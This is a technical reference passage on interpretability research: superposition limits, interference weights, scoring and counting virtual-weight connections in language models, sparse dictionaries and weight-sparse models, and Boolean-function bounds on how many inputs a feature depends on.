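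Garg and colleagues showed that if every overlap is smaller than μ and at most *k* features are active, each with a strength of at most 1, the total interference is less than *k*μ. Every reading is therefore within ε of the correct value if μ is at most ε/*k*. Random directions achieve this with high probability once *d* is of the order of *k*² log *n*. They also proved that no linear readout can work with far fewer dimensions, because *d* has to be at least of the order of (*k*²/log *k*) log(*n*/*k*).

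The number of dimensions needed therefore grows only logarithmically with the number of features, but much faster with the number active at once. For 30 million random directions in 4,096 dimensions, there is at least an even chance that every overlap is below 0.131. With ε = 0.5, overlaps this small guarantee correct readings for up to three active features. For 235 active features, the same construction would need about 16 million dimensions, more than half the number of features (calculations for this reference).

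This guarantee covers every possible combination, including those whose interference all points the same way. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, considered one fixed set of active features with random directions. If there is no other noise, all readings are within ε of the correct values with probability at least 1 − δ when

*d* ≥ (2*k*/ε²) ln(2*n*/δ)

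The required number of dimensions now grows with *k* instead of *k*². With ε = 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, 4,096 dimensions can hold 30 million features if no more than 22 are active. The next table gives the largest dictionary the formula allows for other values of *k* (calculations for this reference).

| Features active at once | Largest dictionary in 4,096 dimensions |
|---|---|
| 20 | 660 million |
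| 25 | 3.9 million |
| 30 | 130,000 |

At 40 active features, the formula covers only about 1,800 features, fewer than there are dimensions. The formula is somewhat cautious. For a dictionary of 30 million features, it allows about 22 active features, while an estimate based on the normal distribution allows about 26 (calculation for this reference). Both figures are far below 235.

This doesn't rule out Haiku's dictionary, because its 235 active features are spread over many layers, their strengths vary, and their directions aren't random. Overlap can even help when features often occur together, as "Christmas" and "December" do, because each is evidence for the other. Vompa notes that this benefit disappears for unusual combinations such as "Christmas in July".

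A model might also recover features with several steps of nonlinear calculation. Garg and colleagues cite a classical result that this requires only about *k* log(*n*/*k*) dimensions, even if every combination of features must be recoverable. Vompa suggests that language models could then hold features too densely packed for an ordinary SAE to recover. If so, *n* could be larger than one would estimate from any current dictionary.

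Garg and colleagues also proved that adding a bias and a ReLU to the linear readout doesn't remove the limit. In experiments by Elhage and colleagues, however, a ReLU made superposition possible. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that results that seem to conflict in this way often assume different inputs or tolerate different errors. In its example, two rare features share one dimension. A ReLU readout can recover both almost perfectly on average, while a linear one leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

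One way for two features to share a dimension is to store the first as a positive number and the second as a negative one. The readout fails when both are active. If each is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the other, that happens on one input in 10,000 (calculation for this reference). The average error is tiny, but Garg and colleagues require the readout to work for every combination of features.

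### A network with known connections

In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah and colleagues looked at interference in networks where they knew which connections should exist. They started with the kind of network that Elhage and colleagues had used, with 100 features and 20 dimensions:

**x′** = ReLU(**W**ᵀ**W** **x** + **b**)

The matrix **W** compresses the 100 input features into 20 numbers, and its transpose **W**ᵀ expands them again. Multiplying the two gives a table of 10,000 virtual weights, one from each input feature to each output feature. The network's task is to reproduce its input, so ideally the weight from each feature to itself would be 1 and the other 9,900 weights would be 0. This is impossible with only 20 dimensions. If every feature's weight to itself is 1, the typical size of the others is at least 0.2 (calculation for this reference).

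Olah and colleagues then trained a second network from a different random seed and plotted the two sets of weights against each other. The real weights were clearly positive in both networks, but the interference weights were unrelated between the two. They had stopped training early because this made the results look more like those from a real language model. With full training, the real weights agreed perfectly. The interference weights became more structured but still did not match.

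Comparing seeds could therefore help identify interference, but researchers must know which features in the two networks correspond. They know this in the toy model, but for two real models they would first have to match the learned features, which is hard even for two dictionaries of the same model.

In fully trained networks where a quarter of the features were active at a time, features formed pentagons, with angles of 72 and 144 degrees between them. In an ideal pentagon, one active feature adds 0.31 to the reading of each of its two neighbours and −0.81 to each of the other two. A bias of −0.31 followed by a ReLU removes all of this interference, although it also lowers the active feature's own reading from 1 to 0.69. But if both neighbours of an inactive feature are active, they add 0.62 to its reading, and 0.31 remains after the bias, so the feature appears to be active (calculations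 for this reference).

In this first model, the real weights are easy to spot because they are large. Olah and colleagues wanted a harder case because they had seen real and interference weights of similar size in an earlier study of a language model. They built a network with 128 features in 16 dimensions and trained it to imitate a larger one:

**y** = ReLU(**A** **x** + **v**)

Here **A** is a known matrix of real connections. The features are in eight blocks of 16, with connections only inside blocks. A tenth of the possible connections within blocks are nonzero, which is about 205 of the matrix's 16,384 entries (calculation for this reference). The smaller network uses separate matrices to compress and expand the features.

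In this network, the real and interference weights overlapped in size, so no cutoff could separate them. This is weak evidence about real models, because Olah and colleagues had searched for settings that produced the overlap, but found none where all the behaviour they wanted survived full training. But *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* later found both helpful and harmful weights among weights of every size in a trained transformer.

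### Two definitions of interference

Olah and colleagues consider two main definitions of an interference weight. The first compares each weight with its ideal value, the one it would have if the features did not have to share dimensions. The difference is interference, so a single weight can be partly real and partly interference. The second definition depends on how removing the weight changes the model's error. The weight is real if the error rises, and entirely interference if the error falls or stays the same.

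The definitions can disagree about a connection that the model needs. Suppose a weight should be 0.1 but is 0.3 because of shared dimensions. By the first definition, 0.1 of the weight is real and 0.2 is interference. By the second, all of it is interference, because removing the weight would reduce the error from 0.2 to 0.1. If the weight were 0.15 instead of 0.3, removing it would increase the error from 0.05 to 0.1, so the second definition would count all of it as real. This calculation, made for this report, ignores the ReLU and assumes that no other feature is active.

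Both definitions are hard to apply to a large model. To find ideal weights, a researcher could give every feature its own dimension and continue training, but this requires a table of *n*² weights. The extra dimensions also let the model learn connections it never had, or change the features themselves. The second definition avoids storing the whole table but requires a separate test for each weight.

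Olah and colleagues therefore compared scores that take less computation, including a weight's size, its average effect and how often it has any effect. They judged these scores against the removal test, counting a weight as real if removing it raised the error by more than 0.0001. The scores looked more promising when the researchers measured the share of the total benefit that the selected weights provided than when they measured the share of real weights found. Selecting weights by these scores could miss many minor ones and still keep most of the benefit on the model's training data.

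### Whether a safety analysis can ignore interference

If Olah and colleagues are right that alignment researchers can probably ignore interference weights, the list of connections to check might be much shorter. These weights don't help the model with its training task, so they seem an unlikely place to find a strategy that training has favoured. But the model still uses them whenever it runs. Olah and colleagues suggest that the possibility of a global analysis of a model may depend on whether researchers can ignore these weights.

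The second definition also uses a weight's average effect on training data, which can hide its effect on an adversarial example. An attacker can make small changes to many features at once, choosing the sign of each change so that the interference adds up.

Suppose an attacker can change all the features freely, but the total size of the change (the square root of the sum of squares) is fixed. By a rough geometric estimate, with *n* features in *d* dimensions, spreading the change over all the features in proportion to their overlaps with one feature moves that feature's reading about √(*n*/*d*) times as far as changing that feature alone. The factor is 2.2 for 100 features in 20 dimensions and 86 for 30 million in 4,096. This estimate, calculated for this reference, ignores the ReLU, and a real attacker can change only the input text or image, so the true advantage may be much smaller.

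In 2022, Elhage and colleagues found that their small networks became more than three times as vulnerable to adversarial examples as superposition formed. They hesitated to apply this to real models because adversarial examples had other good explanations. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), Gorton and Lewis tested the link in both directions, using networks with 100 features in 20 dimensions. Making the features rarer increased both superposition and vulnerability. Adversarial training, in which a network also learns from attacked inputs, reduced both. The amount of superposition didn't fully explain vulnerability, since vulnerability dropped when features formed opposite pairs.

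Gorton and Lewis could not control superposition in a real image classifier, ResNet18, so they compared ordinary versions with adversarially trained ones. SAEs with the same number of active latents reconstructed the activations of the adversarially trained versions more accurately, which they took as a sign of less superposition. This evidence is indirect, because activations that vary in fewer ways would also be easier to reconstruct. A strong attack raised the average number of active latents in the last group of layers from 126 to 351, while a weaker attack barely changed it.

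Adversarial training might also reduce superposition because it makes fragile features useless. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) trained small networks on 30 strong features and 70 weak ones. Adversarial training made the networks drop exactly the 70 weak features. The design made this likely, because the attacks were more than four times as large as the highest value a weak feature could take (calculation for this reference). The result still suggests that superposition and vulnerability can fall together without interference being the only cause of the vulnerability.

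Stevinson and colleagues provide more direct evidence by predicting what the attacks should look like. They trained small networks to pass several classes through fewer dimensions. They then used the directions that represent the classes to calculate the change to the input that would most effectively turn one prediction into another. Attacks found by an ordinary search algorithm closely matched the calculated change, with cosine similarities from 0.92 to 0.97. When each class had its own dimension, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed.

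The directions also explained why an attack on one network can work on another. When correlations in the training data led networks to arrange the classes in nearly the same way every time, 98% of attacks transferred, compared with only 5% when the data left networks free to arrange them differently.

The results for image classifiers were less uniform. Stevinson and colleagues forced a vision transformer to represent ten classes in a small number of dimensions and measured how well the overlaps between classes predicted an attack's side effects on other classes. The correlation was 0.89 with two dimensions but only 0.16 with ten. The two-dimensional model also classified poorly, with 59% accuracy compared with 89%. When they didn't limit the dimensions, the correlation was 0.14 under the weakest weight decay (a penalty on large weights) they tried and rose to 0.79 under stronger weight decay,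 which made the model use fewer dimensions.

Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable to attack but isn't necessary. This is a reason to include interference weights in a list of interactions meant to hold up against attackers. Whether interference matters for alignment is still an open question, because these experiments used small artificial networks and image classifiers, and none tested whether interference can make a language model deceive its users or pursue a harmful goal.

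## How many connections a trained model actually uses

In a language model, unlike a toy model, researchers don't know in advance which connections should exist. A first step that takes little compute is to find the weights that never affect the output. A positive weight between two features that never fire together, for example, has no effect however large it is.

### Reweighting by co-activation

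Ameisen and colleagues used two scores based on this idea. Let *V*(*s*, *t*) be the virtual weight from feature *s* to a later feature *t*, let *a*ₛ and *a*ₜ be their activities, and let E[…] be an average over many tokens. The first score, expected residual attribution (ERA), is

ERA(*s*, *t*) = *V*(*s*, *t*) × E[ *a*ₛ · 1(*a*ₜ > 0) ]

where 1(*a*ₜ > 0) equals 1 if the target is active and 0 if it isn't. ERA is therefore the average amount per token that *s* contributes to *t* through the residual stream, counting only tokens where *t* is active. The second score, target-weighted ERA (TWERA), gives more weight to tokens where the target is strongly active, because weak activity is often hard to interpret:

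TWERA(*s*, *t*) = *V*(*s*, *t*) × E[ *a*ₛ*a*ₜ ] / E[ *a*ₜ ]

Dividing by the target's average activity also stops common targets from scoring higher just because they are common.

Suppose the virtual weight between two features is 0.1, and the source has an activity of 5 whenever it fires and the target an activity of 4. The target fires on one token in 500, and the source is active on half of those tokens. ERA is then 0.0005 and TWERA is 0.25. For another pair with a virtual weight of 2, twenty times as large, both measures are zero if the two features never fire together (calculations for this reference).

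Ameisen and colleagues tried TWERA on a feature that leads their 18-layer model to name a game. Many of the feature's largest virtual weights connected it to features with no clear relation to games. When they sorted the connections by TWERA instead, many more of the top ones made sense, and the sensible ones from the first list, such as the connection to a feature for ultimate frisbee, were still there.

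However, besides removing interference, TWERA also promotes some connections with extremely small virtual weights. A source that is always active at 5 multiplies every virtual weight by 5. A source that reaches the same activity on only 1% of the target's tokens multiplies it by 0.05, so its virtual weight must be 100 times as large for the same score (calculation for this reference). Dense features can therefore rank highly for almost any target. Like other filters based on co-activation, both scores also miss connections in which one feature suppresses another.

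### Large weights that were never used

Ameisen and colleagues measured how often virtual weights go unused. They sampled 1,000 features, spread evenly over the layers, from those that were active on addition prompts and appeared in their pruned graphs. They calculated every virtual weight into and out of these features, then ran about 150 million tokens through the model and recorded which pairs of features ever fired together.

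Most of the weights were small, and in many of the smaller size ranges fewer than 10% had been used. But a significant proportion of the largest positive weights, those above the 99.9999th percentile, were also unused. If the dictionary had 10 million features, the sample had up to 10 billion connections, of which about 10,000 were above that cutoff (calculation for this reference). Unused negative weights are less surprising, because a strong negative weight can itself keep the target from firing.

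Ameisen and colleagues ran this check on the 18-layer research model, although *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* attributes it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. They said the result suggests interference but doesn't prove it, because the sample could have missed the tokens where a connection matters.

The small number of tokens is a serious limitation, because most pairs in the 10-million-feature dictionary would never fire together in so small a sample even if all features were independent. Chance is a less convincing explanation when pairs with the largest positive weights never fire together, since a source that strongly excites a target should activate it at least some of the time, depending on the target's threshold and other inputs. A stronger test would compare large and small weights between features that fire equally often.

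### Connections within one subject

Another way to avoid interference is to look only at features that are active in a narrow domain. Ameisen and colleagues gave the model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept the features that fired on at least ten sums. For the 18-layer model, this left 2,931 features. They could describe each feature by the pairs of numbers that activated it, and most of the connections in the resulting graph made sense given those descriptions. Features for a particular number fed into lookup features, which fed into features for the sum.

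This is the most encouraging result for anyone who wants to read connections directly from the weights, but the graph still has up to 4.3 million pairs of features, and arithmetic is unusually easy to label. Covering a whole model with separate graphs like this one would also miss every connection between domains, such as one between an arithmetic feature and a feature for tax law. Dividing 10 million features into separate domains of this size would give about 3,400 domains, and the pairs inside them would make up only 0.03% of all pairs (calculations for this reference).

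### All the weights of a one-layer model

Co-activation shows that a connection could matter, but not whether it improves the model's predictions. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson measured this in a transformer small enough to expand completely. It has one attention layer with four heads, one MLP, a residual stream of 256 dimensions, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and 2.9 million parameters.

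The researchers approximated the MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 features and multiplied the model's matrices together, which gave each connection its own number. They added the transcoder's errors back separately, so the expanded model gives exactly the same outputs as the original. The expansion has six kinds of connection (counts calculated for this reference from the sizes of the parts).

| From a token or position, unless stated | Virtual weights |
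|---|---|
| To the logit of a possible next token | 21.0 million |
| To a transcoder feature | 21.0 million |
| From a transcoder feature to a logit | 16.8 million |
| To a logit, through an attention head | 83.9 million |
| To a transcoder feature, through an attention head | 83.9 million |
| To another token or position, in an attention score | 104.9 million |

The weights total 331 million. None of them connects one learned feature to another, because the model has only one layer of features.

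For example, in the word ACETYLCHOLINE, the model correctly predicts the final "E" after the token "IN". But the largest direct virtual weight from "IN" promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Contributions from other parts of the model outweigh it. Turner, Wu and Batson see no reason for this weight to be large except that the connections share dimensions. It cannot be removed on its own, because each virtual weight is a product of matrices that thousands of other connections also use.

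### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner, Wu and Batson score each weight in two ways. Its effectiveness is how far it moves the model's predictions, in either direction. They estimate the KL divergence between the predictions with and without the weight. For a weight *w* from a source with activity *s* to the logit of token *j*, the estimate is

effectiveness = ½ *w*² E[ *s*² *p*ⱼ(1 − *p*ⱼ) ]

where *p*ⱼ is the probability that the model gives to token *j*. A large weight has little effect if it promotes a token that the model considers very unlikely. With a source activity of 1, a weight of 3 towards a token with a probability of 0.01% scores 0.00045, while a weight of 1 towards a token with a probability of 10% scores 0.045, or 100 times as much (calculation for this reference).

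A weight's helpfulness is the average increase in the model's prediction error when someone removes it. It is positive for a helpful weight and negative for a harmful one. For a weight to a logit, the change in error on a single token is

ln(1 − *p*ⱼ(1 − e^(−*sw*))) + *sw* if *j* is the correct next token

ln(1 − *p*ⱼ(1 − e^(−*sw*))) if it is not

When *w* is positive, the second expression is always negative, so removing the weight reduces the error. Only this case ever applies to the weight from "IN" to "utions", so that weight is harmful every time it acts. It is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". Sorting by effectiveness moves "utions" far down the list and puts "T" first and "E" second.

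A typical weight helps on some tokens and hurts on others, so Turner, Wu and Batson needed a lot of text to determine its sign. They used a billion tokens for their random samples.

A weight's raw size is sometimes a good guide to whether it helps. A feature for Chinese text has its largest weights to the bytes that begin Chinese characters, and these weights are helpful. But a feature that responds mainly to word endings in French and other European languages has large weights to Arabic-script tokens. Sorting by effectiveness moves those weights down the ranking, though some harmful weights remain near the top.

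Large weights can also cancel out. One feature fires on line breaks in repeated blocks of code, but its largest positive direct inputs come from positions in the text. Attention supplies almost exactly opposite inputs from the same positions, so the sum is nearly constant. The most effective direct inputs are mostly negative weights from spaces and other whitespace, which stop the feature from firing on the wrong tokens. Counting the feature's large inputs would therefore include hundreds of positions that together act like a single constant. Counting only positive inputs would also miss the negative whitespace inputs that make the feature selective.

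Across the model, the most effective weights are overwhelmingly helpful. In a sample of 1,111 weights, the most effective helpful weight in each of the six groups was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Among less effective weights, helpful and harmful ones are mixed together.

### How many weights can be removed

Turner, Wu and Batson removed weights in order from least to most effective and measured the error on new text. They also estimated helpfulness for a random sample of 7,765 weights and calculated how few of them would account for most of the total benefit. The table shows both results, with a rough figure for the fan-in. Each transcoder feature has 25,600 possible inputs, 5,120 of them direct and the rest through the four attention heads. The last column was calculated for this reference and assumes that the remaining weights are spread evenly over the six groups.

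| Weights kept | Number | Result | Inputs per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 182 million | Error rises by 0.0001 nats | 14,080 |
| 30% | 99 million | Error rises by 0.01 nats | 7,680 |
| 15% | 50 million | Error rises by 0.07 nats | 3,840 |
| 13.6% | 45 million | 99% of summed helpfulness | 3,480 |
| 2.4% | 8 million | 90% of summed helpfulness | 620 |

The trained model's error is about 4.9 nats lower than that of random guessing, so a rise of 0.07 nats cancels 1.4% of that improvement (calculation for this reference). Performance was significantly worse when Turner, Wu and Batson kept only the most effective 1% of weights, roughly as many as the original model has parameters.

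The last two rows are estimates, because nobody ran the model with the other weights removed. The effects of removing weights can combine when many are removed at once. The estimates also depend on a few very helpful weights in the sample, so the shares could change with a different sample.

About 48% of the sampled weights had positive average helpfulness, 13% had no effect and about 40% were harmful. Many of the positive averages were too close to zero to distinguish from chance, but the clearly helpful weights still made up tens of percent of the sample. The total effect of the harmful weights was about a thirteenth of that of the helpful ones. If the effects added up, the harmful weights across the whole model would raise the loss by about 0.5 nats (calculations for this reference).

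If the sample is representative, the model has about 158 million virtual weights with positive average helpfulness, 54 times its number of parameters (calculation for this reference). This is possible because changing one parameter changes many virtual weights at once. So a model's parameter count doesn't limit how many connections a full list would need.

Turner, Wu and Batson count connections in a basis of tokens, positions, features and logits, and conclude that the model is "still dense in this basis". Since so many weights are helpful, a better way of scoring them can't shorten the list much. They suspect that a better basis would help more.

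For example, if a vocabulary has 600 capitalised tokens, a feature that fires on all of them needs 600 inputs, but it would need only one if the basis had a single unit for capital letters (example for this reference). Turner, Wu and Batson suggest that units for languages or parts of speech might simplify the model similarly. They also mention methods that break up a model's parameters instead of its activations. One of these, *Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*, looks for simple components that add up to the original parameters, with only a few needed for any one input. Researchers have applied later versions to small transformers, including GPT-2. But these components also communicate through the residual stream, so Turner, Wu and Batson expect similar interference between them.

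### Training dictionaries for sparse connections

Researchers can penalise connections during training instead of sorting them afterwards. The Jacobian SAEs of Farnik and colleagues, which sit on either side of an MLP, penalise the derivative of each output latent with respect to each input latent. This penalty is practical to compute because only pairs of active latents count, and training both SAEs takes only about twice as long as training one ordinary SAE.

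The penalty greatly reduced the number of large derivatives in Pythia-410m. With a moderate penalty, the dictionaries reconstructed the activations only slightly less accurately than ordinary ones, and their latents scored about the same on an automatic test of interpretability. Stronger penalties damaged accuracy, almost entirely in the output dictionary.

A derivative describes only the effect of small changes, so a large change could have a different effect. To check, Farnik and colleagues lowered input latents by 1, compared with a typical activity of 2.5. In 97.7% of pairs, the output changed by almost exactly the amount the derivative predicted. Even without the penalty, derivatives were sparser in trained models than in copies with random weights, so some of the sparsity seems to come from what the model has learned.

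These derivatives are sparse on each token, but an output latent can still have a large fan-in. If it depends on five inputs at a time, but on a different five in each of 200 contexts, its fan-in is 1,000. The method also covers only one MLP at a time.

Fillingham and colleagues tested Jacobian SAEs on a toy model with 216,000 parameters trained on Shakespeare. Their benchmark, SCALAR, adds up the damage to the model's predictions as they remove more connections, so a lower score is better. Jacobian SAEs scored only 8.5% better than ordinary SAEs overall. Jacobian SAEs were better in the two middle layers and worse in the first and last layers, though Fillingham and colleagues attribute the first layer's result to poor tuning.

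Fillingham and colleagues also proposed Staircase SAEs, in which each layer's dictionary contains all the features of the earlier ones plus some new ones. A feature that passes through several layers unchanged can stay a single feature. Across whole transformer blocks, Staircase SAEs scored 63% better than ordinary SAEs relative to the number of possible connections, but 29% worse in absolute terms.

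The two scores differ most in the last block, where the two Staircase dictionaries have four and five times as many features as ordinary ones, and so 20 times as many possible connections. The absolute score was 2.3 times as high, which is worse, but dividing it by 20 gives an improvement of 89% (calculation for this reference). The absolute score is more relevant to someone who has to read the list of connections. Fillingham and colleagues report a relative improvement of 38.7% in GPT-2 Small, but the list may not have become any shorter. The features themselves were no harder to understand. In a blind comparison of 1,000 features of each type, people preferred the two types about equally often.

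A stricter approach is to remove most connections. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes sparsely connected CLTs, which learn which virtual weights to set to zero, so that each latent depends on only a few earlier ones. This approach comes closest to the small fan-in assumption because the remaining connections are the same for every input.

In an exploratory experiment on Pythia-70m, the median latent had about 100 connections. Many of the latents and connections looked interpretable, but some had no discernible pattern. Reconstruction error fell as the number of connections rose, but stayed high even with no limit on connections, because errors accumulated from layer to layer. Many latents also stopped firing during training, as they did in ordinary dictionaries trained the same way.

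The figure of 100 also excludes the unrestricted input that every latent received from the start of the residual stream, and the attention patterns, which the original model still supplied. Feature splitting was another problem, because a latent that could have used one "animal" feature might need separate connections to "elephant", "lizard" and "cat".

### Training the model itself

Gao and colleagues train weight-sparse transformers, which have few connections themselves, so there is no need to match a dictionary to the model. After each training step, they keep only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They compared these models with ordinary ones by searching for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks in Python code, each with two possible answers.

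Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than equally accurate circuits in an ordinary model with similar general ability. A simplified circuit for nested lists needed only seven components and four connections. When Gao and colleagues disabled a circuit's components and left the rest of the model in place, performance on the circuit's task fell sharply.

For a model of fixed size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Adding more possible connections while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both. This suggests that wider models could recover some of the lost predictive ability, but they take more compute to train.

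Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model to explain an ordinary one. They trained the two together with "bridges", which translate the activations of one into those of the other before each attention layer and MLP. The training objective encourages mixtures of parts from both models to make the same predictions as the ordinary model. The results are preliminary, and the sparse model can explain the ordinary one only if both work in the same way.

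A small circuit can be misleading even within one model. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* reports that Drori repeated the weight-sparse training and found that the resulting small, interpretable circuits can be unfaithful to the model's computation. This can happen because the search used by Gao and colleagues selects circuits that do the task with few components, whether or not they make the same mistakes as the full model. If a model has one mechanism that gives the right answer and another that sometimes overrides it, such a search can keep the first and discard the second. The resulting circuit would be smaller and more accurate than the model, but would misrepresent what the model does.

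Gao and colleagues have good evidence against this in at least one case, because their circuit for nested lists correctly predicted mistakes in the full model. A model with few connections can still be hard to understand, since Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim could not reliably explain most of the weights they sampled from one of these models.

### Whether a fan-in of 100 is realistic

In the one-layer model, a fan-in of 100 would keep 0.4% of the possible inputs to each feature. This limit looks too strict, since performance was already significantly worse with 1% of weights kept across the whole model. It isn't ruled out, though, because weights into features are generally less effective than weights to logits, so features may need fewer inputs than an even spread of the kept weights would suggest.

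The result is harder to apply to a large model because it doesn't cover connections between learned features. Most of the inputs are tokens, and a model may need thousands of separate weights to group them. Later layers could start from features that already represent these groups, which would make their connections sparser. But larger models have far more features per dimension and many more layers in which small effects can accumulate. The tiny model was also still improving when training stopped, and some of its transcoder features respond to several unrelated things.

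The length of the list depends even more on how the number of inputs per feature grows with dictionary size. If 2.4% of connections are needed in Haiku's dictionary of 30 million features, as in the table's row for 90% of the summed helpfulness, each feature would have about 360,000 inputs and the list would contain about 10 trillion connections. If the number of inputs per feature stays at 620 instead, the list would contain only 19 billion (calculations for this reference). The one-layer study used a single dictionary size, so it can't show which estimate is closer to the truth.

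Work on larger models shows that some connections can be interpreted, but it has not established how many there are. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) examines the weights from SAE features to tokens in Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1. In the two Gemma 2 models, about a quarter of features mainly promoted a coherent group of tokens, such as different forms of the word "cold". This share depends on cutoffs that Liu and Deng chose by inspection.

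They then switched off samples of these features in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on prompts that strongly activated them. Switching off a feature changed the logit of its top token more than switching off a different feature of matched strength did in 88% to 100% of comparisons, depending on the layer. Large weights to the output can therefore be real and interpretable in models with billions of parameters. But a coherent list of top tokens doesn't show that the many smaller weights are negligible.

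The graphs that Ameisen and colleagues make for single prompts offer a rough comparison for connections between features. Pruning keeps only about one connection in 500, but a pruned graph might still have 300 nodes and 30,000 connections, an average of 100 inputs per node (calculation for this reference). A feature used on many different prompts could easily have more than 100 inputs in total.

That count depends on the cutoff. The pruning is meant to keep about 98% of the influence between the remaining nodes, and a looser standard would leave fewer connections. The count also treats near-copies of a feature as separate inputs. Still, a limit of 100 for ordinary dictionaries looks optimistic at this level of accuracy. Researchers have achieved small fan-ins mainly by building them in, which reduces accuracy or ability.

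A more direct test would be to sample features from a large model and measure how many inputs are needed to predict each one's activity across varied text. Repeating this with dictionaries of several sizes would show whether that number levels off or keeps growing as the dictionary gets larger.

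## Boolean functions, low degree and few relevant variables

Measuring how many inputs each feature needs would take a lot of computation in a large model. Mathematicians have studied the more general question of when a function of many on/off variables must depend on only a few of them. Their results apply to features if we treat each one as on or off, ignoring how strongly it fires.

### The Fourier expansion

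A Boolean function has on/off inputs and an on/off output. Write +1 for on and −1 for off. Just as with 1 and 0, there is exactly one way to write the function as a sum of products of its inputs, as O'Donnell (2021) explains in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*:

*f*(**x**) = Σ *c*(*S*) × (the product of the inputs in *S*)

The sum, called the function's Fourier expansion, runs over all 2ⁿ sets *S* of inputs, including the empty set, whose product is 1. The coefficient *c*(*S*) is the average, over all 2ⁿ possible settings of the inputs, of the output multiplied by the product of the inputs in *S*.

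Three functions of three inputs show how this works.

**Parity** is on when an odd number of inputs are on. This is the same as *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃, so the expansion has a single term.

**AND** is on only when all three inputs are on. The expression (1 + *x*₁)(1 + *x*₂)(1 + *x*₃)/8 is 1 in that case and 0 otherwise. Doubling it and subtracting 1 gives the required outputs of +1 and −1. Expanding the result gives a constant term of −3/4 and a coefficient of 1/4 for each of the seven nonempty sets of inputs.

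**Majority** is on when at least two inputs are on. The first input agrees with the majority in six of the eight cases and disagrees in two, so its coefficient is (6 − 2)/8 = 1/2. The product of all three inputs agrees with the majority only in the two cases where the inputs are all the same, so its coefficient is (2 − 6)/8 = −1/2. The constant and the pairs have coefficients of zero, because reversing every input reverses the majority but leaves the product of any pair unchanged.

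| Function | Constant | Each input | Each pair | All three | Influence of each input | Total influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | −3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Parity | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Majority | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | −1/2 | 1/2 | 3/2 |

The square of a coefficient is called the weight of its set, and the weights of any Boolean function add up to 1. Most of the theorems below use the terms in the last two columns.

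- **Degree** is the size of the largest set with a nonzero coefficient, as Bun (2022) defines it in *Spectral Concentration and Learning*. All three functions in the table have degree 3.
- **Influence** is the share of all possible inputs on which flipping one particular variable changes the output. A variable is relevant if its influence is above zero.
- **Total influence** is the sum of the influences. It equals the average number of variables that could each change the output alone. It also equals the sum of every set's weight multiplied by the set's size.
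- A ***k*-junta** is a function that depends on at most *k* variables. Its degree is therefore at most *k*.

Degree is the same as the order of an interaction, because writing "off" as 0 instead of −1 doesn't change the size of the largest product. But it can greatly change the number of products, and therefore the count of interactions. The AND of 20 features is a single product when written with 0 and 1, but has 1,048,576 nonzero coefficients when written with −1 and +1 (calculation for this reference). The same change takes the parity of those features from more than a million products to one.

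### Low degree limits the number of variables

A function whose output is strictly on or off can have only a few relevant variables if its degree is low. Nisan and Szegedy proved in 1994 that a Boolean function of degree *d* has at most *d* × 2^(*d* − 1) relevant variables. Its total influence is at most *d*, because the weights add up to 1 and every set with nonzero weight has at most *d* variables. Each relevant variable also has an influence of at least 1/2^(*d* − 1). This is because the difference the variable makes to the output is a nonzero polynomial of degree at most *d* − 1, and such a polynomial is nonzero on at least that fraction of inputs. Dividing *d* by this minimum influence gives the bound.

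In *An Asymptotically Tight Bound on the Number of Relevant Variables*, Chiarelli, Hatami and Saks (2018) removed the factor of *d* and proved a bound of about 6.6 × 2ᵈ. In *Relationships between the number of inputs and other complexity measures*, Wellens (2020) lowered it to 4.394 × 2ᵈ, which is lower than the original bound when *d* is at least 9. Chiarelli, Hatami and Saks also constructed functions with 3 × 2^(*d* − 1) − 2 relevant variables, so the bound can't fall much further. The table compares the three formulas, using values calculated for this reference.

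| Degree | Nisan–Szegedy limit | Wellens limit | Example with this many variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 17 | 4 |
| 3 | 12 | 35 | 10 |
| 5 | 80 | 140 | 46 |
| 10 | 5,120 | 4,499 | 1,534 |
| 20 | 10.5 million | 4.6 million | 1.6 million |

The first row shows that if pairs are enough to state exactly when a feature is on, the feature can depend on at most four others. A feature with 100 relevant inputs must have degree 6 or more, and one with 620, the rough fan-in for 90% of the helpfulness in the one-layer model, must have degree 8 or more (calculations for this reference). A strictly on/off feature therefore cannot have both a fan-in of 100 and an order of 2, but a logit or a feature's level of activity can, because it can take many values.

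A simple way to build functions with many variables and a low degree is to use a new variable to switch between two functions that share no variables. This adds 1 to the degree and more than doubles the number of variables. Repeating this step produces a decision tree that checks only *d* variables on any one input but has 2ᵈ − 1 in total. A feature could work like this if it depended on different inputs in different contexts.

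The bound also weakens if inputs have more than two levels. *An upper bound on the number of relevant variables* (Valyuzhenich, 2026) bounds the number for on/off functions whose inputs take three or more values. With three levels, such as off, weak and strong, a function of degree *d* has at most 8.25 × 3ᵈ relevant variables. At degree 5 that is about 2,000, compared with 80 for two-level inputs (calculation for this reference).

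### Low total influence

A real feature is unlikely to have exactly low degree, since one tiny high-order term raises the degree. Total influence is less sensitive to such terms. If a function has total influence *I*, less than a share ε of its weight can lie on sets larger than *I*/ε, because a share of ε or more would push the total above *I*. For example, with a total influence of 2, less than 10% of the weight is on sets of more than 20 features.

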